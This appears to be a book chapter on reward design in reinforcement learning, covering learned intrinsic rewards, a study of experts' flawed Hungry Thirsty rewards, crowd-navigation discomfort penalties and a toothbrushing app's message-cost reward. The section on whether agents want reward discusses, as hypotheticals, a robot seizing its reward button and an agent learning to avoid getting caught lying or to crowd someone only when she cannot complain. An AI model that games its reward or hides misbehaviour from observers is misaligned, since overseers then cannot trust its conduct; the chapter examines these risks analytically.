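Trying every candidate reward is feasible when the reward consists of four numbers, but not when it depends on a video image. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) replaced the exhaustive search with an evolutionary one. They expected reward search to be most useful when environments vary, when they change over time, and when the agent has little time to learn.

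Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, found a way to improve the reward while the agent is learning. Their agent contains two neural networks. One is the policy, with parameters θ, and the other, with parameters η, computes an added reward r_η for each observation and action. Training alternates between updating θ and updating η.

The inner update changes the policy to earn more of the summed reward, r_task + λr_η:

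θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J_sum(θ)

J_sum is the expected return from both rewards together, λ is the weight of the added reward, α is the step size, and ∇_θ gives the direction of change in θ that raises the return fastest.

The outer update changes the added reward so that the new policy earns more of the task reward alone:

η′ = η + β∇_η J_task(θ′)

Here β is another step size. The task return doesn't contain η, so the added reward can affect it only through the policy. The chain rule splits this effect into two factors:

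∇_η J_task(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_task(θ′) × ∇_η θ′

Suppose θ is a single number that controls how often the agent drinks, and η is the bonus for a drink. If raising η by 1 makes the inner update raise θ by an extra 0.02, and raising θ by 1 adds 50 points of task return, then raising η by 1 adds 0.02 × 50 = 1 point, so the outer update increases the bonus. If extra drinking lowered the task return, the outer update would reduce the bonus.

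The factor ∇_η θ′ is easy to calculate, because the inner update is an explicit formula. For an action a_t taken in state s_t, it is

∇_η θ′ = αλ [Σ γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i)] ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

with the sum running over the steps i from t onwards. The bracket measures how a change in η would alter the added reward that the agent collects from that action on. The last term is the change in θ that makes the action more likely. The other factor, ∇_θ′ J_task, strictly requires a fresh episode with the new policy. To save time, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the difference in how likely the two policies are to take each action.

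The calculation covers only the next policy update, so it doesn't directly credit a bonus whose benefits appear only after much more learning.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. It beat the same learner without the added reward in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. However, they reported the best of several settings for the new method on each game and left the baseline at its defaults, which somewhat favors the new method. A second test used five simulated bodies that learn to move. They received the task reward only every 20 steps, and the method was not tuned for individual bodies. It did better than the baseline on four and worse on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". The researchers also trained policies on the added reward alone, leaving the task reward out of the inner update. On three of the five bodies, these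 policies did about as well as those trained on the sum of the two rewards, so the added reward had evidently captured much of the task.

In the method from *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the designer first lists events that might matter, such as eating and drinking, and the algorithm learns a reward with one weight for each event. It adjusts the weights so that the learned reward would push the policy in the same direction as the task reward, without differentiating through the policy update. The policy trains only on the learned reward.

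On a 5 × 5 version of the Hungry Thirsty world, this method earned more task reward than the 2018 algorithm, potential-based shaping, a novelty bonus or the task reward alone. The weight for drinking ended up about as large as the weight for eating, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the agent had learned how important water is. But equal weights would be a risky description of the task, because if every drink counts, an agent that maximised this reward perfectly could stand at the water and drink forever. The weights evidently helped this learner during this training run, but they wouldn't necessarily be a good reward for another learner.

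### Thirty experts choose four numbers

In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. To study the effects of trial and error, they shortened the Hungry Thirsty task to episodes of 200 steps and began with simulations. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. One reward yielded roughly 5,000 to 20,000 hunger-free steps over all of training at 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

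Many of those 5,196 rewards are combinations that nobody would choose. But the different learning algorithms' rankings also agreed weakly or not at all for 107 rewards that people had written.

Those 107 came from a study with 30 participants at four US research universities: a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, all with research experience or thorough coursework in reinforcement learning. Each participant had an hour to choose the reward's four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 worked on the 6 × 6 grid and struggled so much that the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

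Booth and colleagues checked whether each reward described the task by computing its best policy and comparing that policy's hunger-free time with that of the best policy for the plain success measure. Of the 30 participants' rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. All but one of the 30 participants had added incentives beyond the success measure, although every available algorithm could learn without them.

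The researchers also looked for overfitting, meaning that a reward suits one learning algorithm at the expense of others. They used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on all the rewards from 22 participants, who had each tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant had discarded a reward that yielded 138,092 hunger-free steps with one of these algorithms and submitted one that yielded 1,031.

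The bonus went to the best combination of reward and algorithm, so participants had every incentive to fit one to the other, but the retest didn't use their algorithm. The 68% figure therefore shows that a reward tuned this way is unsafe to reuse, or to use as the standard for comparing algorithms, not that participants did the job badly.

The invalid rewards are harder to excuse. Most came from ranking the four states by how good it is to be in them, which 83% of participants did when choosing the numbers. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that not being thirsty is better than not being hungry. This led to a reward of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither.

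As a ranking of moments this is defensible. But the learner adds the numbers up. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects up to 0.3 points a step. Suppose the food is 9 steps away, the longest walk on the small grid. On a lucky trip, the agent arrives before it gets thirsty, eats for about 10 steps and walks back thirsty. Ignoring discounting, it earns

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7 points

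in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. The best policy is therefore to drink indefinitely and never eat. In the reward that Singh and colleagues found, by contrast, thirst makes a difference of only 0.04 a step, while eating earns at least 0.51 more than idling at the water.

Only 30% of participants mentioned this kind of accumulation. One of them warned that an agent might collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but submitted a reward function with that flaw when food and water were far apart.

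Booth and colleagues note that earlier research found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. This matters for any reward built from user experience. If a passenger rates each second of a ride from −1 to 1 and a designer uses the ratings as rewards, ten seconds at −0.2 count as twice as bad as one second at −1, whether or not the passenger would agree. Because the ratings describe only individual moments, the designer also has to ask about whole rides.

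To address the overfitting, Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. This is the same distinction as between F and r, and it resembles Knox's advice to keep shaping in a separate function.

### Does a rewarded agent want the reward?

So far, "reward" has meant a number that steers learning. In everyday use, the word also suggests something the agent wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and so "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", but that the agent need not end up pursuing reward itself.

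Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press triggers an update to the robot's network. The network is processing trash, arms and bins at the time, so the update strengthens the computations that deal with those things. The robot may later learn that the button triggers the updates. But no past update has strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so Turner sees no reason why the robot should now grab it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward with the task unfinished to having the task finished with no reward.

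One objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these proofs depend on more thorough exploration than any real-world agent could survive. Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but says it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward in training, such as tidy floors. Evolution likewise selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such.

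Turner limits the claim in several ways. He later specified that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, and he excludes agents that learn with a table, like the one in the Hungry Thirsty world. He also concedes that some people seem to care about reward for its own sake. If an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, reward may be the only thing the tasks have in common, which could strengthen reward-seeking. The argument makes it unsafe to assume that a trained agent wants reward, but it doesn't show that no trained agent will.

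Both Turner and Booth and colleagues object to treating reward as a rating of how good a state is, but for different reasons. Booth and colleagues think the designer should consider the sum of rewards, because that is what the algorithm maximises. Turner thinks the designer should ask which behaviour each reward will strengthen, instead of looking at the sum. The participant's reward for drinking fails by both standards, because it adds up to more than the reward for eating and strengthens drinking at every step.

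Steven Byrnes, whom Turner credits with spotting part of the mistake earlier, also separates reward from motivation. In his view, designing a reward function means writing code that a computer can run, whereas designing a motivation usually means describing in ordinary language what the system should care about. Someone with a perfect description would still have to write the code, and even good code may produce a different motivation from the one described. Many people avoid an addictive drug that they would find rewarding, because they have learned to expect harm from it. People act on what they expect, but rewards help form those expectations, so Byrnes wants much more research on reward functions. Turner instead tells researchers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise.

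Byrnes worries that a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying. Discomfort penalties have the same problem. If the office robot loses points whenever the woman at the desk complains, it might learn to keep its distance, or to pass close by when she is on the phone and can't complain.

"Task motivation" can therefore refer to three things: a person's wish to have the task done, the task reward a designer writes to represent that wish, and whatever tendency the agent learns in training. A high task reward doesn't prove that the agent has a strong tendency to do the task. Finding out what the agent has learned requires testing it in a situation where the possible motives lead to different actions.

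Two Hungry Thirsty agents that have both learned the task well may behave the same way, even if only one was trained with the thirst penalty. Both walk to the water when they are thirsty and to the food when they are not, so an observer who sees only their behaviour can't tell which one lost points for being thirsty.

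## Robots among pedestrians: pricing the discomfort of being crowded

The office robot in the earlier examples lost points for each second it spent within arm's reach of the woman at the desk. Researchers who train robots to move through crowds use almost the same kind of penalty, and many of them use the same numbers. The reward goes back to CADRL, a system in which simulated robots learn to get past each other without communicating, described by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A different Chen and Liu adopted it for SARL, whose neural network learns which of the people nearby matter most for the robot's path (Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*). At each step, the robot receives the reward from the first row that applies:

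| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot collides with someone | −0.25 |
| The gap d to the nearest person is under 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The task reward is the 1 the robot receives for arriving. There is no time penalty, because discounting already makes a late arrival worth less. A collision often ends the episode, as in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025), so the robot loses the task reward as well as receiving the collision penalty, which is small by comparison.

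The second row is the discomfort penalty. It is zero at a gap of 0.2 m, 0.05 at 0.1 m, and almost 0.1 when the robot is about to touch someone. (The formula in the 2016 paper has a minus sign before d/2, which would penalize the robot more for a wider gap. This is presumably a misprint, since the formula has a plus sign in later papers that credit it to the 2016 paper.) The penalty depends only on the nearest person, so squeezing between two people is penalized no more than squeezing past one.

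### What a close pass costs

SARL uses a discount factor of 0.9, adjusted for the robot's preferred speed. At a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, it multiplies a reward that arrives after t seconds by 0.9ᵗ, regardless of the length of the time step.

Suppose the direct route to the goal takes 10 seconds. Halfway there, the robot spends one second next to somebody at a gap of 0.1 m. With steps of 0.25 seconds, it loses 0.05 points four times, which discounting reduces to

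0.05 × (0.9^5 + 0.9^5.25 + 0.9^5.5 + 0.9^5.75) = 0.114

The discounted goal reward is 0.9^10 = 0.349. A detour that avoids the person but adds x seconds reduces it by 0.349 × (1 − 0.9ˣ). This loss equals the discomfort penalty of 0.114 when x is about 3.7, so the robot gains from any detour that adds less time than that.

Where a person is standing can greatly change how long a detour is worth taking to avoid crowding them for one second. The right-hand column below uses a variant of the penalty explained underneath.

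| When the close pass begins | Detour with the same cost | Same, with the penalty scaled by step length |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the trip | 7.6 s | 1.4 s |
| Halfway | 3.7 s | 0.8 s |
| One second before the goal | 2.3 s | 0.5 s |

A person near the start gets more protection than a person near the goal, because the penalty applies immediately while the goal reward is still far off. If the goal is more than about 16 seconds away, the penalty for spending one second 0.1 m from a person at the start exceeds the discounted goal reward, so the robot would score higher by never moving. SARL's robot averaged less than 11 seconds per trip, so its tests wouldn't have exposed this problem, but it could matter on longer trips, such as down a hospital corridor.

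The right-hand column follows *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026), which presents its basic reward as the one used in CADRL and SARL but multiplies the discomfort penalty by the length of a step. A quarter-second step at a distance of 0.1 m then subtracts 0.0125 points instead of 0.05. The two versions agree if a step lasts one second, which is how far CADRL looked ahead. A designer who copies the unscaled formula and shortens the steps to make the robot react faster also increases the penalty per second of discomfort, probably unintentionally.

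In tests, SARL's reward favored a faster robot that came closer to pedestrians. Chen and colleagues compared SARL with ORCA, a hand-written rule for avoiding collisions, to which they added a safety margin. The robot using ORCA never came within 0.2 m of a pedestrian and took 12.3 seconds on average. The robot using the full version of SARL spent 3% of its time within 0.2 m and took 10.6 seconds. Its average return was 0.334, against 0.284 for ORCA. Real pedestrians might not prefer the SARL robot, but the people in these 500 tests were simulated, and ORCA steered them too. The researchers also ran SARL on a real Segway robot, but they report no ratings from anyone who encountered it.

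### Is 0.2 metres far enough?

The point where the penalty starts may matter more than how steeply it rises, because it can in effect set the distance at which robots pass. If the penalty applies only to gaps below 0.2 m, a robot that leaves a wider gap avoids no further penalty and usually arrives later, so training pushes it towards 0.2 m. This happened with CADRL. Partway through training, two robots passed each other with a gap of more than 0.4 m, which Chen and colleagues describe as "too much slack". By the end, the gap was about 0.2 m. In random tests with two robots, the smallest gap averaged 0.199 m.

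Twenty centimetres is less than half the distance that Edward Hall, the anthropologist who named the study of personal distance "proxemics" in the 1960s, gave as the boundary between intimate and personal distance, which was about 45 centimetres. *SocNavGym* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) also uses 0.45 m to measure whether a robot respects people's personal space. However, Hall was mainly describing people who were interacting with each other, and strangers passing in a corridor may tolerate less room for a second or two. People may also feel differently about a machine. So Hall's figure doesn't settle how much room a robot should leave, but it makes 0.2 m hard to accept without evidence.

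Researchers often evaluate these robots against a stricter standard than they use in training. Zhou and colleagues use the 0.2 m penalty in training but count every approach within 0.5 m as discomfort in their tests. Van Der Meer and colleagues also train with 0.2 m, then measure how much of its path a robot spends more than 0.5 m from everyone. A robot that passes people at 0.3 m therefore gets no discomfort penalty in training but scores badly in evaluation.

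A mismatch like this can be justified. In the Hungry Thirsty world, the reward that worked best differed from the measure of success. But Singh and colleagues found that reward by testing thousands of candidates against the measure, whereas later researchers mostly adopted the 0.2 m figure from earlier ones.

In *EmoBipedNav*, Zhu, Raju and colleagues (2025) compared discomfort zones of different sizes by training Digit, a two-legged robot, in simulation. The reward function subtracts a flat 0.1 for each walking step inside a person's discomfort zone, so a slight intrusion gets the same penalty as a near-collision. The size of the zone depends on the person's emotion: 0.2 m if happy, 0.35 m if neutral, and 0.5 m if angry, sad, fearful or surprised. They trained other versions with a fixed zone of 0.2 m or 0.5 m. They then tested all the versions in 500 simulated trials, using the emotion-based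 distances to count intrusions.

| Zone used in training | Steps too close to people | Steps too close to static obstacles | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m for everyone | 1,583 | 51 | 95.0% |
| 0.5 m for everyone | 1,386 | 395 | 93.8% |
| Depends on emotion | 1,420 | 213 | 94.0% |

Training with a 0.5 m zone around people instead of a 0.2 m zone reduced intrusions on them by only about an eighth. One likely reason is that the robot, Digit, walks at 0.4 metres per second at most, while the simulated pedestrians prefer 1 metre per second, so it often can't get out of their way. Digit also came much closer to static obstacles. That is a good trade if the obstacle is a pillar, but it shows that a larger zone around people leaves the robot less room to keep away from everything else.

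Zhu and colleagues also tried a heavier penalty of 0.6 points for each step in a discomfort zone, the same as for a collision. The robot intruded less often but took longer to reach its goal. They don't publish the figures, so we can't calculate the delay per avoided intrusion. They tuned the final weights by hand and call the result "suboptimal".

Zhu and colleagues base their emotion-dependent distances on experiments in which people kept further away from someone who looked angry or sad than from someone who looked happy. Those experiments measured the comfort of the person looking at the angry face, but the robot's reward applies the result to the comfort of the angry person, who may or may not want more room. They also tested the real Digit among people, with a camera to estimate their emotions, but report no ratings of how comfortable those people felt.

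### Learning the penalty from people's judgments

A penalty based on distance, even a well-chosen distance, misses much of what makes an encounter unpleasant. Kapoor and colleagues note that the penalty is the same whether the robot approaches from the front or from behind. A robot can also disturb two people in conversation without entering the personal space of either.

SocNavGym, their simulator, therefore offers a learned discomfort score. A neural network called SNGNN-v2, trained on people's opinions of how disturbing a robot is in various situations, gives each moment a score s between 0 (extreme disturbance) and 1 (none). The penalty is

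δ × (1 − s)

where δ is a scaling factor. People's opinions thus determine how bad one situation is compared with another, but the designer still sets the trade-off weight by choosing δ.

Kapoor and colleagues trained one robot with this penalty and another with a distance penalty that starts at 0.6 m. They tested each robot for 100 episodes in each of three simulated rooms. In the most complex room, the robot with the learned score ran out of time in 4% of episodes, compared with 53% for the distance-trained robot, and collided in 1%, compared with 13%. In the second room, the learned-score robot was faster but hit a person in 6% of episodes, while the distance-trained robot never did. In the simplest room, which had one person and a plant, the learned-score robot ran out of time more often (26% compared with 10%).

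The robot trained on the learned score was also about four times less disturbing by that score in the most complex room. This is weak evidence of comfort, because the robot was trained to do well on the same score. It also spent less than half as long in the room, and dividing the disturbance by the average time to the goal reduces the fourfold difference to less than twofold. No people judged the trained robots.

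The two rewards also treat progress towards the goal differently. The reward with the learned score always gives points for progress, while the distance reward stops giving them when the robot is inside someone's discomfort zone. Continuing to reward progress near people could by itself make a robot less likely to get stuck in a crowded room. In the most complex room, the robot trained with the distance reward stood still for an average of 81 steps per episode, and the other for less than one. A fairer test would give both robots the same progress reward and change only the discomfort penalty.

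Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, let people's judgments determine the trade-off as well. In their method, FAPL, a person compares two recorded segments of robot movement and says which is better, or that they are equally good. A neural network learns to give every step a reward such that preferred segments have higher totals. In the usual form of this model, the probability that the person prefers segment A to segment B is

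e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) and R(B) are the totals. If A is a quick pass with a total of 2 and B is a slower, wider one with a total of 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. If people keep choosing B, training raises its total and lowers A's. Each choice between a quick pass and a wide one therefore says something about how much delay a person would accept for more room. Judging whole segments also partly addresses the problem with momentary ratings described earlier, that a learner adds them up in ways the rater never considered.

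People can hardly say which of two segments of random movement is more polite, so FAPL first rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar states, which makes its behaviour more varied. It also adds demonstrations by people steering the robot. People then compare the pairs of segments for which the model's predictions are least certain.

Wang and colleagues tested FAPL in simulation and with 10 people who shared a space with a physical robot, and report that it led to more natural and desirable behaviour. Ten people is a small sample, but most of the robots in this section have had no such test. FAPL combines the task reward and the discomfort penalty in one network, which makes the robot harder to adjust later. A hospital that wants a more cautious robot has no separate weight to increase and may have to collect new comparisons. The person who compares the segments may also feel differently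 about the robot's behaviour than the person it passes.

### A cap on discomfort

Designers can also avoid fixing a weight in advance by setting a limit on discomfort. This approach, known as constrained reinforcement learning, looks for the policy that does the task best while average discomfort stays within the limit:

maximise E[T] subject to E[D] ≤ c

Here T is the total task reward, D the total discomfort and c the cap. A common way to solve this is to train on T − λD while adjusting λ. The algorithm raises λ when discomfort is above the cap and lowers it when discomfort is below, though never below zero. λ works like a trade-off weight, except that training finds its value.

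Take the office robot again. Its quick route earned 12 points before any discomfort penalty but crowded the woman at the desk for 3 seconds, and the slow route earned 6 points and disturbed nobody. If the cap is an average of 1 second per trip, the best policy takes the quick route on a third of trips and the slow route on the rest. It then earns

(1/3) × 12 + (2/3) × 6 = 8 points

per trip. The matching λ is 2, the weight at which the robot switches routes. A fixed weight would not reliably produce this policy, because at exactly 2 every mixture of the two routes scores the same, and at any other weight the robot always takes the same one.

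A limit of one second of crowding per trip is easier to discuss with office staff than a weight of 2. But somebody still has to choose the limit and decide whether it applies to the average or to each trip. An average of one second allows three seconds of crowding on every third trip, while a limit on each trip would rule out the quick route altogether. If the limit isn't binding, discomfort below it carries no penalty, so the robot isn't rewarded for reducing crowding further, even where it could do so with almost no loss in task performance.

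CADRL started from a constraint on collisions. Chen and colleagues defined the problem as reaching the goal in the shortest expected time without ever overlapping another robot. In training, they replaced this constraint with the 0.25-point penalty, so the robot can accept some risk of collision to arrive sooner. When the SARL researchers tested their version of CADRL among simulated pedestrians, it collided in 3% of trips.

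Van Der Meer and colleagues enforce part of the condition directly by restricting the robot's possible speeds and turns before it acts, so that its next position won't overlap with obstacles detected by its laser scanner. When they added this restriction to a simpler network and changed how the network represents its actions, collisions with obstacles in simulation fell from 12.6% of episodes to 1.5%, but timeouts rose from 0.9% to 5.4%.

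A limit on discomfort could have a similar side effect, since a crowded corridor may leave no route that satisfies it. One planner in the same study, DRA-MPPI, estimates the risk of collision along many possible paths. In the first set of tests, it stayed more than 0.5 m from people for 93.5% of its path, more than any other system, but ran out of time in 18.5% of episodes. When its predictions of where people would go were too uncertain, it estimated a high risk of collision on every path. DRA-MPPI has no discomfort limit, but a robot with a very strict one could get stuck in the same way.

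### Counting the other person's prospects

The penalties so far depend on what the robot does to people at the moment, but it can also inconvenience them without coming close, for instance by stopping in a doorway or making them walk around it. CADRL's training includes a small correction for this. If one robot arrives with less than 1 second of delay and the other is more than 2 seconds late, the first one loses 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues report that without this penalty, robots often drove straight for their goals and left others to yield.

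van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and reward the robot for leaving people free to move. Their measure is empowerment, which expresses how much a person's choice of action can influence what happens next:

ε(z) = max I(z′; u | z)

z is the situation around the person, u is the person's action and z′ is the situation that follows. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions.

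Suppose the woman at the desk gets up and can step in four directions. In open space, her four choices lead to four different places, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot and the furniture block three directions, those three choices all leave her where she is, so she has only two possible outcomes and her empowerment is 1 bit. If all four directions are blocked, it is zero. A robot that maximised its own empowerment might push people out of its way, so van der Heiden and colleagues use the empowerment of the people around it.

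The combined reward is

R = (1 − β) × (people's empowerment) + β × (environmental reward)

with β = 0.25. The environmental reward is close to the one at the start of this section, so it includes both the goal and the 0.2 m discomfort penalty. Van der Heiden and colleagues call the empowerment term intrinsic and treat the task as part of the external reward. The value of β doesn't mean that people's freedom counts three times as much as the task, because one term is in units of information and the other in points.

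In 500 simulated tests, the empowerment-trained robot and SARL each spent 3% of their time too close to people, defined as within 0.1 m. In another comparison, simulated pedestrians took 10.7 seconds to reach their goals when they shared the space with SARL and 9.1 seconds with the empowerment-trained robot. They were just as fast when they couldn't see the robot and so never made way for it. The empowerment-trained robot's own trip took 0.3 seconds longer than SARL's. The distance measure did not capture the 1.6-second delay per pedestrian, which suggests that designers should measure how long other people's trips take as well as how close the robot comes.

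The researchers also asked 30 people to steer a simulated pedestrian across the robot's path and rate the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. Participants found the empowerment-trained robot more social than the alternatives. Their ratings record people's opinions of the robot, which the simulated pedestrians could not provide, but participants encountered it only on a screen, which is not the same as having it pass them in person.

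However, people don't always want a robot to preserve their freedom of movement. The man who ordered the parcel wants the robot to come to him, even if it briefly blocks his way. Empowerment counts every place he could walk to, whether or not he wants to go there.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, instead add the expected future return of others to the robot's reward. In simplified form, this is

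R = α₁ × (robot's task reward) + α₂ × (others' expected future return)

The two weights can make the robot anything from self-centred to selfless. Suppose the office robot can leave its trolley in a doorway or spend 3 more seconds putting it away. If five people would each lose 4 seconds squeezing past, leaving it there saves the robot 3 seconds but delays the others by a total of 20. If each lost second subtracts one point and α₁ = 1, the robot puts the trolley away when α₂ is above 0.15.

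To make this calculation, the robot has to estimate what other people are trying to do. Empowerment doesn't require this estimate. If the robot wrongly assumes that nobody uses the doorway, it will leave the trolley there at any value of α₂. The experiments used grid worlds, so they don't show how well a robot could estimate real people's goals. But if the robot knows that the man is waiting for his parcel, his expected return gives it a reason to approach him, while his empowerment gives it a reason to stay out of his way.

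## A toothbrushing app: brushing quality minus the burden of messages

The robots in the last section are penalized for the discomfort people feel at the moment a robot comes too close. A phone message is quick to dismiss, but much of the harm it can do comes later, when someone who has had too many stops paying attention to them. Oralytics, a smartphone app for people at risk of dental disease, subtracts a penalty for this later harm from its reward. Its users brush with an electric toothbrush that contains sensors. Twice a day, an hour before the user usually brushes, a learning algorithm decides whether to send a message. The message may be about a gift for the user or for a charity, ask a question, or give feedback on earlier brushing.

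Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed the reward for each decision:

R = Q − C

Q is the quality of the next brushing session, and C is the cost of the message, which is zero if the app doesn't send one. They define quality as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is how many seconds the person brushed and P is how many of those seconds they pressed too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap of 180 keeps the algorithm from gaining anything by encouraging people to brush too long.

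Q is still a proxy. The team considered including how evenly people brush the four quarters of the mouth, but left it out because the toothbrush delivered that information for only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study. A person who spends two minutes on one side of the mouth can therefore score 120.

### What a message costs

The cost depends on two averages over the past week, or 14 decision times. B̄ is the person's average brushing quality, and Ā is the share of decision times at which the app sent a message. Both give recent sessions more weight, so the latest counts for 11% of the average and the oldest for 4%. If the app sends a message, the cost is

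C = ξ₁ × [B̄ > b and Ā > a₁] + ξ₂ × [Ā > a₂]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The team set b at 111 seconds, the median brushing duration in an earlier study (counting anything over 120 seconds as 120). They set a₁ at 0.5 and a₂ at 0.8. They included the first part of the formula because they believed that people who already brush well get annoyed sooner. The second part applies to everyone who has recently had a message before about 80% of sessions.

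The team planned to use 100 for both ξ₁ and ξ₂. With those values, another message to each of these three users would cost:

| User | Recent brushing (B̄) | Recent messages (Ā) | Cost (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 seconds | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ben | 130 seconds | 0.60 | 100 |
| Carla | 130 seconds | 0.85 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

If Ana's message share rose to 0.85, her next message would cost 100.

Since C is subtracted from seconds of brushing, it is also in seconds. A message to Ben is worthwhile only if it raises his next score by more than 100 seconds on average. He already averages 130 and can't score more than 180, so that is close to impossible. Carla's penalty is higher than the maximum score. A penalty of 100 therefore effectively bans messages to people over the thresholds.

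The algorithm doesn't apply the ban strictly, for two reasons. First, in the trial it had to send a message with a probability between 20% and 80%, so that researchers could later compare occasions with and without one. Second, it predicts rewards with a linear formula, which can't reproduce a penalty that jumps from 0 to 100 at a threshold. The formula spreads the jump over neighbouring situations, so the penalties for messaging people like Ben can also make the algorithm less likely to message someone whose share is only 0.45.

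### Burden as lost future brushing

The algorithm is a contextual bandit. It learns to predict the immediate reward of each action in each situation, and ignores the action's effect on later situations. Trella and colleagues chose this simple learner because each person provides only 140 noisy data points and the algorithm has to run for months without anyone altering it. A learner that modelled how messages change people over time would have to estimate many more quantities from the same data.

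Without a cost term, the bandit would send a message whenever it expected even a slight improvement in the next session. A planner, meaning a learner that takes later effects into account, would consider more. Let V be the discounted total of future brushing quality that the person can be expected to achieve if the app makes the best decisions from then on. The planner sends a message if

E[Q | send] + γE[V | send] > E[Q | don't send] + γE[V | don't send]

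where E is the expected value and γ is the discount factor. Moving the terms for the future to the right gives

E[Q | send] − E[Q | don't send] > η

with

η = γ(E[V | don't send] − E[V | send])

The left side is what the message adds to the next session, and η is the future brushing it loses. A bandit assumes that its actions don't affect the next situation, which is the same as setting η to zero. But if its reward is Q − C, it sends a message when

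E[Q | send] − E[Q | don't send] > C

C takes the place that η had in the planner's rule. If C equalled η in every situation, the bandit would make the same decisions as the planner.

For example, suppose a message tonight would add 15 seconds of brushing but would also make each of the next ten messages 2 seconds less effective. Ignoring discounting, η is 20. The planner doesn't send the message, because sending it would lose 5 seconds of brushing overall. A bandit with no cost term would send it, but setting C = 20 would prevent that.

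Trella and colleagues call C a "crude proxy" for η. With the planned values, C can only be 0, 100 or 200, whereas the real loss would differ from person to person. C is also calculated the same way every day, even though a message on the last evening of a 70-day trial can't reduce any later brushing that the trial measures.

Because C corrects for later effects that the bandit ignores, giving the same reward to a planner would count the burden twice. If a message adds 30 seconds of brushing tonight but loses 20 later, a planner rewarded with Q alone sends it for a net gain of 10, while one rewarded with Q − 20 calculates 30 − 20 − 20 = −10 and doesn't send it. The actual distortion would be somewhat larger, because each message also raises Ā, which makes later messages more likely to incur a penalty.

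The cost term therefore resembles the thirst penalty in the Hungry Thirsty world, which helped a weak learner but would have been unnecessary for a strong one. Trella and colleagues train the algorithm on Q − C but judge its success by total Q. If they replaced the bandit with a planner, they should remove C, or reduce it if the planner looked only a few days ahead.

The derivation also means that annoyance matters only as far as it reduces brushing. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), which describes the same system, calls the second part of the reward a proxy for participant burden and defines it as the "cost of current action on the effectiveness of future actions". Someone who resents every message but keeps responding has an η of zero, so by this definition the right penalty for messaging that person is also zero.

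A designer who thinks irritation matters in itself needs another term:

R = Q − C − w × D

D would measure how unpleasant the messages are, perhaps from a short questionnaire, and w would be the number of seconds of brushing worth giving up to avoid one unit of unpleasantness. If a planner replaced the bandit, the reward would still include this discomfort penalty but no longer include C. Leaving the penalty out is defensible in a trial where volunteers get at most two messages a day, but it would be harder to defend in an app that an insurer required people to use.

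### Choosing the size of the cost

The team tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in simulation. They had brushing records from 13 people who had used the same kind of toothbrush but had received no messages. They fitted a model of how each person brushed without messages, then made assumptions about how much messages would help. A message could make a simulated user more likely to brush or improve the quality of their brushing, but it could never make their brushing worse.

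Simulated users could also tire of messages. If a user met either condition in the cost formula, the effect of later messages shrank by a factor E. A week later, the simulator checked again. If the user still met a condition, the effect shrank by the same factor once more, and otherwise it recovered completely. With E = 0.5, two bad weeks in a row left messages a quarter as effective. With E = 0, a single bad week made them useless until the user recovered. (The simulation doesn't model how people decide whether to brush, a question for the next section.)

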